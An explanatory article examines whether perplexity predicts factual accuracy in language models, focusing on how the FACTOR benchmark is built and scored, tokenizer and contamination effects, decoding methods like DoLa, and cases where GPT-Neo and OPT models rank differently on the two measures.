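# Does Perplexity Predict Factual Accuracy in Language Models? The FACTOR Benchmark and the Evidence Since

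## What do perplexity and factual accuracy measure?

A language model is a program that, given the start of a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot writes by using these probabilities to pick one piece after another. Perplexity measures how good the predictions are. To calculate it, researchers take a text the model has not seen, look up the probability the model gave to each piece that came next, and average the results. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced the measure in 1977 for speech recognition, and it later became the standard one for language models.

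Predicting an encyclopedia article well seems to require some knowledge of its subject, so people also use perplexity as a rough measure of how much knowledge a model has, and sometimes of how truthful its output is. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues at AI21 Labs, 2023) tested part of this idea with FACTOR, a benchmark that checks whether a model rates a true sentence as more likely than similar but false versions of it. Models with lower perplexity mostly had higher FACTOR scores, but in some pairs the model with lower perplexity had the lower FACTOR score.

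### Log-loss and perplexity

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts them one at a time. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Such products soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so software adds logarithms instead. The log-loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next, and perplexity is its exponential:

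$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),\qquad \mathrm{PPL}=e^{L}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give probabilities that make a convenient worked example. They come from a very simple model that looks only one word back, with counts from 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. For the request "I want English food" the model's predictions are:

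| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| English | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| **Whole sentence** | 0.000031 | 10.39 |

Dividing 10.39 by five tokens gives a log-loss of 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the perplexity is e to the power 2.08, or about 8. The model's average uncertainty was that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over the guide's vocabulary of 1,446 words would have a perplexity of 1,446.

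Nearly two thirds of the loss comes from the word "English". If the customer had wanted Chinese food, the sentence would have been about six times as probable, because people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often, but it would have been no truer. Jurafsky and Martin note that probabilities like these reflect grammar, the habits of people using a restaurant guide, and culture. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) add that perplexity measures information in the information-theoretic sense, so two sentences that mean the same thing can score differently. Factual knowledge also affects perplexity, since a model that has learned where a politician was born will predict the town's name better. But that name may be only one of thirty tokens in the sentence, and perplexity averages over all of them.

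Researchers compare models by corpus perplexity, which is a model's perplexity on a fixed collection of human-written text. They judge a single sentence or generated answer by passage perplexity, which applies the same formula to that text alone.

### Comparing models fairly

A perplexity score means little by itself, because some texts are easier to predict than others. A fair comparison of two models uses the same test text, which should not be in either model's training data. It also gives both models similar amounts of preceding context, because the first few tokens of a passage are hard for any model to predict. Muhlgay and colleagues therefore capped every model's input at 1,024 tokens.

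Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model cuts "English" into "Eng" and "lish", gives "Eng" the probability of 0.0011 that the first model gave "English", and then predicts "lish" with certainty. It assigns the sentence the same probability as before, but the loss of 10.39 nats is now spread over six tokens instead of five. The log-loss drops to 1.73 and the perplexity to 5.6, although the predictions are no better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, an Alignment Forum post that compares 19 models, estimates this effect at up to 21.6%.

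The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per character converts the total loss to bits and divides it by the number of characters. With N tokens and T characters,

$$\mathrm{BPC}=\frac{N}{T}\log_2 \mathrm{PPL}$$

"I want English food" has 19 characters including spaces, and its loss is about 15 bits, or 0.79 bits per character, under either tokenizer. Many papers use bits per byte, which divides the loss by the number of bytes that store the text. For any one text, the two measures differ only by a constant factor, the average number of bytes per character. This factor can vary between languages because an English letter takes one byte, while a character in a script such as Khmer typically takes three.

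Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte is not fully tokenizer-agnostic, although it is commonly thought to be and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes it that way. They took untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral metric should give them all the same score. On English web text, though, the score was 3.24 bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and 3.93 with a vocabulary of about a million. A larger vocabulary cuts the text into fewer tokens but makes each one harder to guess, and the two effects do not cancel. Even an untrained model also benefits from the tokenizer, because the tokenizer's designers built its vocabulary from common strings.

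Their results for trained models are more relevant to using perplexity as a proxy. They examined models with the same number of layers, trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers, and compared bits per byte with scores on four benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and programming. Since lower bits per byte is better, a useful proxy would show a strongly negative correlation. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on mathematics, and the correlation on grammar was close to zero. None of these benchmarks tests factual knowledge, and the models differed little in overall ability, which makes any correlation hard to see. Still, a small gap in bits per character between two models with different tokenizers is weak evidence of anything beyond compression. Bits per character remains the better unit because it at least gives the same score to the same predictions.

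### Factual accuracy and truthfulness

Factual accuracy is the share of a model's tested answers, choices or claims that are true. Truthfulness is the tendency to avoid asserting falsehoods, and a model can achieve it by declining to answer. For example, one model might answer all 100 questions on a test and get 60 right, while a second answers 50, gets 45 right, and replies "I don't know" to the rest. Counted over all 100 questions, the first model is more accurate, at 60% against 45%, but it asserts 40 falsehoods and the second asserts only five. The accuracy ranking also depends on the denominator, because a study that counts only attempted answers would score the second model at 90% and the first at 60%.

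Developers can shift a system along this trade-off without changing the information stored in its model. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) recommends testing a system with questions about invented things, such as a software vulnerability with an identifier from the year 2037, where the right response is to say that no such thing exists. It warns that an instruction to admit ignorance can also make the system refuse questions it could have answered. Perplexity on a fixed text doesn't measure any of this, because the model can't abstain and must assign probabilities to the possible next tokens even when it hasn't learned the answer.

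Researchers measure factuality in three main ways. One is to have the model choose between true and false sentences, as FACTOR does by comparing the mean log-probability of each candidate. The experimenter decides which facts to test, so the test can cover rare facts adequately. But the model doesn't write any text and can't decline to answer.

Short question answering is closer to how people use models. The model fills in a blank or answers a question, such as where Barack Obama was born, and the experimenter compares the reply with a known answer. Scoring is easy, and the experimenter again controls which facts are tested. Muhlgay and colleagues object that fill-in-the-blank tests put the model in a "simplified, synthetic setting", unlike the running text in which factual errors usually occur.

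The remaining method is to let the model write freely and check what it wrote. FActScore, the best-known metric of this kind, is the share of individual claims in a generated text that a reference source supports. It tests the behavior people care about, but it covers only the facts that appear in the model's output. Muhlgay and colleagues argue that such scores over-represent the facts a model readily produces and under-represent the "long tail" of rare ones. A model that generates mostly well-known facts can therefore score well even if it has learned few others.

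These methods differ in how closely they are related to perplexity. A choice between sentences uses the same token probabilities as perplexity, so some agreement between the two is almost built in. Fact-checking free text uses only the words the model produced, so agreement with perplexity there would be stronger evidence that perplexity predicts factual accuracy.

### Three claims that often run together

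"Perplexity predicts factual accuracy" can mean at least three things:

- Models with lower corpus perplexity are more factual.
- A model's low-perplexity passages are more often true.
- A model that predicts text better lies or errs less when someone asks it a question.

Testing the claim that models with lower perplexity are more accurate requires comparing many models on the same text and the same test of facts, as Muhlgay and colleagues did with 17 open models. The claim that a single model's lower-perplexity passages are more accurate could be false even if the claim about models were true. Larger models might predict text better and be more accurate overall, while each still gave its lowest perplexity to stock phrases and popular myths.

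People who build error detectors rely on some version of the claim about passages. *Ask a Local* (2025), for instance, describes a method that uses the perplexities different models give to each word to find hallucinated spans, the parts of an answer that a model has made up. Because those perplexities are on different scales, the method first rescales each model's values by its perplexities on the question, which nobody expects to contain a hallucination.

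Arguments against perplexity also move from claims about individual passages to claims about models. Rudd and colleagues imagine a model that answers a question about the Apollo 11 mission with a fluent paragraph on airline safety. The paragraph might well have low perplexity under that model, and they conclude that perplexity is "not a reliable measure of task performance or factual accuracy". This is a fair warning about judging a passage by its perplexity, though they did not measure anything. It leaves open whether a model that predicts thousands of Wikipedia articles better than other models do is also more factually accurate.

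The claim about questions goes a step further, from predicting what people write to answering them. To a base model, trained only to predict text, a question is more text to continue, and the likeliest continuation may be another question or a wrong answer of the sort people post on forums. Such a model could assign a higher probability to the true sentence in an encyclopedia article and still produce the false one in a conversation where a false one would be typical. This is hardly lying, but it is a different failure from not having the fact.

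Most people only use assistants, which developers make by training a base model further on example replies, on human preferences between replies, or on rewards for good results. After this post-training, the model's probabilities serve mainly to determine what the assistant says rather than to estimate what a human author would write next. Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance or to sound surer than it should, and corpus perplexity wasn't designed to measure either change. The FACTOR study tested only base models, from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, so its results are direct evidence on the claim about models but only indirect evidence on what an assistant says when asked.

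### How perplexity became the usual proxy

Developers use perplexity mostly because it is easy to measure. Jurafsky and Martin write that the only way to know whether a change to a language model helps with a task is to run the whole application with it, which often takes a lot of resources, so developers want a quick measure that needs no application. Perplexity also needs no labels, because the right prediction at each point is the next token in the text, and one pass through the model yields its predictions for every position in a passage. Developers of base models track log-loss during training anyway, because training reduces it. A factuality test needs someone to establish what is true, and often someone to read what the model wrote.

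Researchers have also used perplexity to evaluate retrieval-augmented models, which look up documents and add them to the model's input before it predicts. A main reason to build these models is to ground their output in facts. Yet Muhlgay and colleagues list four prominent papers from 2020 to 2023 that relied on perplexity, and they explain that no available metric tested a controlled set of facts in a text-generation setting. If perplexity falls after retrieval, the retrieved document may have supplied the right date, or only the names and phrases that articles on the subject tend to share.

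## How does FACTOR turn a body of text into a factuality test?

FACTOR stands for Factual Assessment via Corpus TransfORmation. Muhlgay and colleagues start with documents that the experimenter trusts, and a language model writes false versions of one sentence from each document. A company planning to use a model in medicine could run the same procedure on medical texts to test the facts that matter there.

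### From a document to four completions

FACTOR first selects a sentence from the document as the true completion, excluding headlines and sentences of fewer than ten words. All the text before that sentence becomes the prefix. In the paper's main example, the prefix ends with the statement that a man named Donne became the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. The true completion is "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985."

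InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022 that preceded ChatGPT, then writes sentences that contradict the original. It introduces five types of error, which Muhlgay and colleagues took from a scheme for classifying mistakes in machine-written summaries:

| Error type | What goes wrong | Change to the Donne sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The subject or object | "Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu" becomes "the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands" |
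| Predicate | The action or state | "became" becomes "declined the position of" |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | "1985" becomes "1987" |
| Coreference | Whom or what a pronoun refers to | "his" and "he" become "her" and "she" |
| Link | The order or cause of events | "After" becomes "Before" |

Each error type has its own prompt with worked examples, and the software uses a prompt only on suitable sentences. The circumstance prompt, for instance, applies only to sentences with a date, time or place to change. InstructGPT must write its planned edit before the new sentence, which keeps the edits small. It also produces several contradictions per request, because separate requests gave less varied results in early trials.

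Small edits matter because a model could otherwise pick out the true sentence by its style. Muhlgay and colleagues wanted each false completion to be grammatical, close to the original and internally consistent. If the original says that a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2017, changing 2017 to 2009 breaks the last requirement, because anyone can reject the new sentence without knowing the couple.

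InstructGPT's candidates don't always meet these requirements, so two automatic filters screen them. One is a DeBERTa model trained to detect whether one passage contradicts another. It compares each candidate with the true completion, both preceded by the last part of the prefix, and keeps those with a contradiction probability above 0.6. Muhlgay and colleagues chose this threshold after labeling 40 samples by hand, and 96% of the candidates that passed were contradictions. The same threshold would have removed 87.5% of the coreference errors, so they lowered it to 0.3 for that type, but the filter still removed 75% of them.

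The other filter checks fluency with GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in a family that OpenAI released in 2019. A candidate *c* survives if its mean log-probability is no more than 0.2 below that of the true completion *c*⁺:

$$\frac{\log p(c)}{|c|}>\frac{\log p(c^+)}{|c^+|}-0.2$$

Here |*c*| is the length in tokens. The candidate's perplexity under GPT-2 Small can be at most about 22% higher than the original's. There is no lower limit, so a false sentence with lower perplexity than the true one also passes. This filter was less precise, at 78%.

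From the survivors the software picks three false completions, each of a different error type if enough types remain.

### Scoring an item

The model under test never sees the four completions side by side. It reads the prefix followed by one completion at a time, and it gets the item right if the true completion has the highest mean log-probability:

$$c^{+}=\underset{c\,\in\,\{c^{+},\,c_1^-,\,c_2^-,\,c_3^-\}}{\arg\max}\ \frac{\log p(c\mid t)}{|c|}$$

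where *t* is the prefix and the three *c*⁻ are the false completions. Since perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean, this is the same as choosing the completion with the lowest passage perplexity, given the prefix. FACTOR accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. Guessing would give 25%.

Suppose the Donne item used the entity, predicate and circumstance errors, and a model gave them these invented log-probabilities:

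| Completion | Tokens | Total log-probability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20 | −36.0 | −1.80 |
| Entity error (Queen's Representative) | 18 | −35.1 | −1.95 |
| Predicate error (declined the position of) | 23 | −43.7 | −1.90 |
| Circumstance error (1987) | 20 | −37.0 | −1.85 |

The true completion has the highest mean, so the model gets the item right. Without the division by length, the entity error would have scored highest because it has two fewer tokens. Each extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number no greater than one, so shorter sentences tend to have higher totals.

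Dividing by length can also favor a longer sentence. The predicate error replaces one word with four, and the last three, "the position of", are easy to predict after "declined". If they brought the total to −40.25, the mean would be −1.75 and the false sentence would score higher, although the true sentence as a whole would still be about 70 times as probable. The circumstance error raises neither problem. It has the same length as the true completion, and everything before the year cancels out, so the result depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to 1985 or 1987.

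### How good are the items?

Muhlgay and colleagues applied the method to three sources. Wiki-FACTOR uses Wikipedia articles from the validation split of The Pile, a public training corpus, meaning the part set aside for testing. News-FACTOR uses Reuters articles from 2021 onward. Expert-FACTOR uses ExpertQA, a set of questions and long answers from specialists in fields such as medicine and law, with each question and its answer serving as one document. The authors then checked 954 false completions by hand:

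| Dataset | Items | False completions checked | Contain a false claim | Fluent | Self-consistent | Mean edit distance from the true completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 2,994 | 414 | 97.6% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 2.3 |
| News | 1,036 | 300 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 2.1 |
| Expert | 236 | 240 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 83.8% | 4.0 |

These percentages are for single completions, and each item has three that are meant to be false. If the flaws fall at random, about a third of the Wikipedia items have at least one such completion that is not self-consistent, and about 7% have at least one that isn't false. An inconsistent completion makes the item easier, while one that isn't false makes it unfair because a model can lose the point by preferring an acceptable sentence. Every model is tested on the same flawed items, so the flaws probably distort the absolute scores more than the ranking.

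Some of the inconsistency may come from the worked examples in the prompts. In one, lobsters must "retain" their exoskeleton "in a process called ecdysis (moulting)", although moulting means shedding it. Another is ungrammatical. The FACTOR paper also warns that the prompts, which were written for Wikipedia, may work less well in specialized fields. This fits the larger edits and lower self-consistency in the expert set.

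A completion can also be internally consistent but conflict with the prefix. The entity error in the Donne item returns him to the post he has just left, so a careful reader can reject it without knowing anything about Nauru. They can reject the coreference error too if the article has already called him "he". But only someone who knows about his career can tell whether 1985 or 1987 is correct. FACTOR accuracy therefore reflects both stored knowledge and attention to the preceding text, in a mixture that varies by dataset. Errors of time, place or manner make up 24% of the checked completions from Wikipedia but only 7% of those from the expert set.

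The GPT-2 Small filter introduces a bias. Besides clumsy sentences, it removes false sentences that GPT-2 Small rates as unlikely because they are false. This makes the test harder for GPT-2 Small, and probably for the larger GPT-2 models, which were trained on the same data. The bias could account for some of the gap between GPT-2 and other model families on FACTOR. Its effect is limited, though, because the filter scores each sentence without its prefix, while the test includes the prefix. It should also matter less for comparisons between GPT-Neo and OPT, since neither was used for filtering.

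The true completion is always the original text, and the false ones always contain a machine's edits, so a model that could tell original prose from edited prose would beat chance without knowing any facts. Edits of about two words leave little to detect, but there is more to detect in the expert set. A good control would add machine-edited completions that are still true.

In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) ran a similar control on search models, which convert texts to lists of numbers or relevance scores. Each model picked the completion that best matched the prefix. GPT-4.1 then reworded the true completions without changing their meaning. On items that a model had previously answered correctly, accuracy fell to around 30%, so most of those answers had depended on the original wording. The test covered one retriever and one reranker, neither of which chooses by the probability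 of the text. Base models might also lose accuracy after such rewording, since log-probability depends on phrasing as well as content, but these results don't show how much.

### The first scores

The 17 models in the original study ranged from 110 million to 66 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Within each family, larger models generally did better. On Wiki-FACTOR, GPT-Neo models scored 46.3% at 2.7 billion parameters, 53.5% at 6 billion and 58.0% at 20 billion, the highest score of any model. OPT-66B, the largest model tested, scored 57.7%. On news, OPT-66B scored highest, with 68.1%. Muhlgay and colleagues infer that the two families' training data suited different domains.

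OPT-30B had the best score on the expert set, 55.9%, beating OPT-66B, which is more than twice its size. The set has only 236 items, so the 95% margin of error is about six points either way, and the smaller model's lead may be due to chance. The margin is about three points for the news set and two for Wikipedia.

All three scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing, even though the source documents were chosen so that none of the models had trained on them. The FACTOR paper suggests that the models may have trained on the same facts in other documents, or that the prefix may imply the answer. It suggests that the prefix may help most in news, where an article usually stays with one event, but leaves the analysis to future work.

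### Newer models and contaminated sources

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, give scores for six later base models. The table also shows each model's score with DoLa, a method that changes how a model's layers produce its predictions:

| Model | Wiki | Wiki with DoLa | News | News with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
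| LLaMA-7B | 58.3% | 62.1% | 58.2% | 61.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.5% | 66.2% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| LLaMA-33B | 68.3% | 69.0% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| LLaMA-65B | 72.1% | 70.4% | 62.8% | 63.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 60.5% | 63.3% | 74.0% | 74.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6% | 64.6% | 75.9% | 75.9% |

LLaMA-7B matches the original study's best Wikipedia score with about a third of the parameters. Scaling LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion parameters adds almost 14 points on Wikipedia but fewer than five on news. Mistral-7B, a model of about the same size as LLaMA-7B released later in 2023, scores two points higher than LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia and nearly 18 points higher on news.

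Meta's next generation of models shows the same pattern. *HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wiki-FACTOR accuracy barely changed between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B, from 58.6% to 59.0%, while News-FACTOR accuracy rose from 58.4% to 72.0%. The paper doesn't give a cause. A plausible one is that the newer models trained on more recent web pages, including coverage of the events in the Reuters articles or the articles themselves. The selection of training text also matters, since the older OPT-66B beat LLaMA-65B on news, which recency can't explain.

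A model that trained on a test article may have memorized the original sentence, in which case it would prefer that wording to any edited version, true or false. This differs from learning about the event from other reports, which gives the model factual knowledge. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to search the models' training data for the articles.

Wiki-FACTOR has a similar weakness. Its passages come from the Pile's validation split and were not in the training data of the GPT-Neo and OPT models, which used the training split, or of GPT-2, which did not use Wikipedia. But a model trained on a full copy of Wikipedia has trained on the true completions word for word, right after their prefixes. AI21 Labs has also published the benchmark's data online, so a web crawl could pick up the false completions as well.

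Contamination would also make perplexity and FACTOR accuracy agree more closely without making the model more useful, because memorizing an article lowers a model's perplexity on it and raises its accuracy on items from it. Small models don't seem to have memorized much, since three different 7-billion-parameter models all score near 60% on the Wikipedia items. The 72% score at 65 billion parameters could reflect more knowledge, more memorization or both.

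Scores from different papers also may not be comparable, because the scoring rule varies. Wu, Zeng and Ding report that base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families typically reach 60 to 70%, and that the search models built from them mostly fall to 25 to 35%, close to chance. They compute perplexity over the prefix and completion together and describe this as the original protocol, but the original formula divides the completion's log-probability by the completion's length alone.

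The change in scoring can alter whether a model gets an item right. Suppose the Donne prefix has 200 tokens and an average loss of 3 nats, which is high but possible for a difficult text. The true completion brings the total loss to 636.0 nats over 220 tokens, or 2.891 per token. The predicate error brings it to 643.7 over 223, or 2.887, so the model now gets the item wrong. The error's three extra tokens add about 2.6 nats each, which is less than the average for the whole sequence, so they lower that average. When the completions have equal length, the two rules always agree. The 60 to 70% range is therefore a rough guide to where newer base models stand, but a gap of a few points between it and an older score may come from the change in scoring.

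### A yardstick for decoding methods and edited models

By June 2026, Scopus listed 33 citations of the paper by Muhlgay and colleagues. FACTOR is commonly used to test methods meant to make an existing model more factual. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the best known. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a prediction can be read off after any of them. When the right answer is "Olympia", the probability of "Seattle" stays similar from layer to layer, while that of "Olympia" rises in the later layers. DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's, which favors words whose probability rises late.

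In its developers' tests, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B from 58.6% to 62.2% on Wiki-FACTOR and from 58.3% to 62.0% on News-FACTOR, but it added only 0.2 points for LLaMA-65B on Wiki-FACTOR. Sakai and colleagues later found that DoLa lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 1.7 points, though they ran the model in a compressed 8-bit form, which may account for some of the difference. Jiang and colleagues' method disrupts part of a model's attention mechanism to provoke errors, then steers the model away from the resulting predictions. It raised the Wiki-FACTOR scores of both LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B by about two points.

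None of these methods gives the model new information. A four-point gain from DoLa means either that the model had information its ordinary probabilities didn't fully reflect, or that the adjustment happens to suit this kind of test. In both cases, FACTOR accuracy isn't a direct count of the facts a model has stored.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) come close to criticizing the benchmark in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*. They tested four ways of decoding with Llama-2-7B-chat, an assistant model. DoLa cut the model's accuracy on Expert-FACTOR from 64.8% to 47.9%, a loss of 40 items out of 236, and slightly lowered its scores on the other two sets. Their own method gained less than two points on each set. They suggest that FACTOR requires outside knowledge, which decoding can't supply. They also repeat Chuang and colleagues' point that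 FACTOR's long sentences contain many tokens that carry no facts.

The objection about long sentences is partly right. Each version's total log-probability is divided by its number of tokens. Words before the edit have the same probabilities in the true and false versions, so they affect the comparison only when the versions differ in length. Words after the edit can also affect it, because their probabilities depend on the text before them. A FACTOR item focuses much more on a fact than perplexity over a whole article does, but ordinary words can still determine which version scores higher.

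Results for edited models raise a harder question, about which facts a factuality test should cover. Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, compared FACTOR with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. In the multiple-choice version they used, a model earns a point if it gives the best true answer a higher likelihood than the false ones. Two methods that alter a model's internal activations did very well on TruthfulQA and much less well on FACTOR:

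| Model | TruthfulQA | Wiki-FACTOR | News-FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 23.6% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 34.6% | 43.8% | 53.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 24.6% | 58.7% | 72.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B with TruthX | 50.7% | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B with Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning | 24.5% | 61.1% | 74.9% |

ITI uses a classifier trained on TruthfulQA, so its gain there may not carry over to other facts. Hu and colleagues suspect that TruthX is overfitted too. Their own fine-tuning, by contrast, raised scores on both FACTOR sets by more than two points but didn't raise this TruthfulQA score. Both benchmarks compare the likelihoods of true and false statements, yet they differ on which of these models improved. So if perplexity and FACTOR give conflicting results, that alone doesn't show that the perplexity result is the misleading one.

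## Where do FACTOR and perplexity rank models differently?

Muhlgay and colleagues compared the two measures on Wikipedia text. They calculated each model's perplexity on 300 of the articles behind Wiki-FACTOR, about 367,000 tokens, and plotted it against the model's Wiki-FACTOR score. They report a high correlation but no coefficient. A high correlation is unsurprising because the models varied widely in size, and larger models tend to do better on both measures. But the two measures sometimes ranked models of similar quality differently, and people who use perplexity as a proxy often need to choose between such models.

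The FACTOR paper gives figures for two pairs of models. Each pair has one model from EleutherAI's GPT-Neo family, which here includes GPT-J-6B, and one from Meta's OPT family.

| Model | Family | Perplexity (lower is better) | Wiki-FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | GPT-Neo | 9.0 | 46.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | OPT | 10.1 | 46.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | GPT-Neo | 7.4 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | OPT | 7.6 | 57.7% |

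In both pairs the GPT-Neo model has the lower perplexity and the OPT model has the higher FACTOR accuracy.

### Could the reversals be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and a different sample would give slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for the size of this error, for one score and for the gap between two:

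$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Here *p* is a model's accuracy, *n* is the number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same items. With 2,994 items, each of the four scores has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The FACTOR paper doesn't report ρ. Setting it to zero gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the gap between two models' scores, which is probably too high because models tend to get the same items wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the standard error of a gap is about the same as that of a single score, which here is 0.9 points.

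| OPT model's lead | Points | Items | 95% interval with ρ = 0 | 95% interval by Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B over GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.3 | about 9 | −2.2 to 2.8 | −1.5 to 2.1 |
| OPT-66B over GPT-J-6B | 4.2 | about 126 | 1.7 to 6.7 | 2.4 to 6.0 |

OPT-2.7B's nine-item lead could easily be due to chance. It would be statistically significant only if the two models had disagreed on no more than about 20 items, and two models from different families that each miss more than half the test almost certainly disagree on far more. OPT-66B's lead would be significant even if it had disagreed with GPT-J-6B on every item. Muhlgay and colleagues picked this pair after seeing the scores of 17 models, which form 136 pairs, and picking a pair that way favors gaps that are large by chance. But by Wang's rule the lead is 4.6 standard errors, which is too large for that choice to explain.

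The perplexities also have sampling error, which the paper doesn't estimate. The difference between 7.4 and 7.6 is 0.027 nats per token, though the unrounded difference could be anywhere from 0.013 to 0.040. Muhlgay and colleagues describe the perplexities of GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B as similar. The difference between GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-2.7B is 0.115 nats, about four times as large.

GPT-Neo-2.7B had much better perplexity than the other 2.7-billion-parameter model but no measurable advantage in FACTOR accuracy. OPT-66B scored four points higher on FACTOR than GPT-J-6B, even though the two nearly tied on perplexity. In neither pair did the model with clearly better perplexity score clearly lower on FACTOR, but both results show limits to what perplexity can predict.

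### Tokenizers and formatting

A difference in tokenizers could create a false reversal in the rankings, since both measures divide by the number of tokens. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) states that the OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer, and *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of language models, lists the same tokenizer for GPT-J-6B. The perplexities of GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B are therefore directly comparable.

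The catalog doesn't list a tokenizer for GPT-Neo-2.7B. A tokenizer could explain the model's lead of 0.115 nats over OPT-2.7B only if it split the articles into about 5% more tokens than GPT-2's does. Such a large difference seems unlikely on this kind of text, given the figures in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022). GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model in the GPT-Neo family, has its own tokenizer, which shares only 73.5% of its vocabulary with GPT-2's. Yet on the Wikipedia part of the Pile's validation split, that tokenizer produces 12.69 million tokens and GPT-2's produces 12.61 million, a difference of 0.6%.

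That small difference makes GPT-NeoX-20B's perplexity look slightly better than it should. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) describes the usual correction, which uses the token counts to convert a model's log-loss to its equivalent with GPT-2's vocabulary. If a model has a perplexity of 7.0 and uses 0.6% more tokens, its corrected perplexity is about 7.1.

Formatting may have distorted the comparison more. Zhang and colleagues normalized the whitespace in the parts of the Pile used to train OPT. If the 300 articles kept their original line breaks, OPT models may have predicted those breaks poorly. Suppose one token in 50 is a line break, and OPT-66B's loss on each is 1.3 nats higher as a result. That alone would produce the whole 0.027-nat gap between OPT-66B and GPT-J-6B. FACTOR accuracy would hardly change, because FACTOR compares single sentences that follow the same prefix. This is a conjecture,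 but researchers could easily test it by excluding line breaks from the perplexity average.

### A difference between families

The four published results suggest that the same percentage cut in perplexity comes with nearly the same gain in FACTOR accuracy in both model families, but that OPT models score about five points higher at any given perplexity. From GPT-Neo-2.7B to GPT-J-6B, perplexity falls from 9.0 to 7.4 and accuracy rises by 7.2 points, or 3.9 points for every 10% cut in perplexity. From OPT-2.7B to OPT-66B, the rate is 4.1 points. On the line through the two OPT models, a perplexity of 9.0 corresponds to an accuracy of about 51%, while GPT-Neo-2.7B scored 46.3%.

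Each line is based on only two models, so these figures are rough. If they are about right, a GPT-Neo model needs a perplexity about 12% lower than an OPT model's to reach the same FACTOR accuracy. Someone could then rely on perplexity to choose between sizes within one family, but using it to choose between the families would sometimes lead them to pick the model with the lower FACTOR score.

Muhlgay and colleagues also ran GPT-Neo and OPT models with retrieval, fetching a Wikipedia document every eight tokens, and FACTOR accuracy rose for every model. The relative gains were smaller than the perplexity gains that earlier research had reported for the method, but this doesn't necessarily mean that retrieval improves prediction more than factuality. If a 10% cut in perplexity again goes with four points of accuracy, a model that starts at 50% rises to 54%, a relative gain of only 8%. The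 accuracy gain would therefore look smaller even if the two measures agreed perfectly. The perplexity gains were also measured on a different set of Wikipedia articles.

Training data could also explain the two reversals, though Muhlgay and colleagues use it only to explain why GPT-Neo models lead on Wikipedia and OPT models lead on news. EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J-6B on the Pile, which is also the source of the test articles. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models from many developers, found that those trained on the Pile were consistently the best at predicting Pile text. Zhang and colleagues trained OPT on books, news, Reddit conversations and only some parts of the Pile. Those parts included Wikipedia, so both families had trained on many of the same facts. Familiarity with the Pile's style and formatting would lower the GPT-Neo models'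 perplexity without teaching them any more facts.

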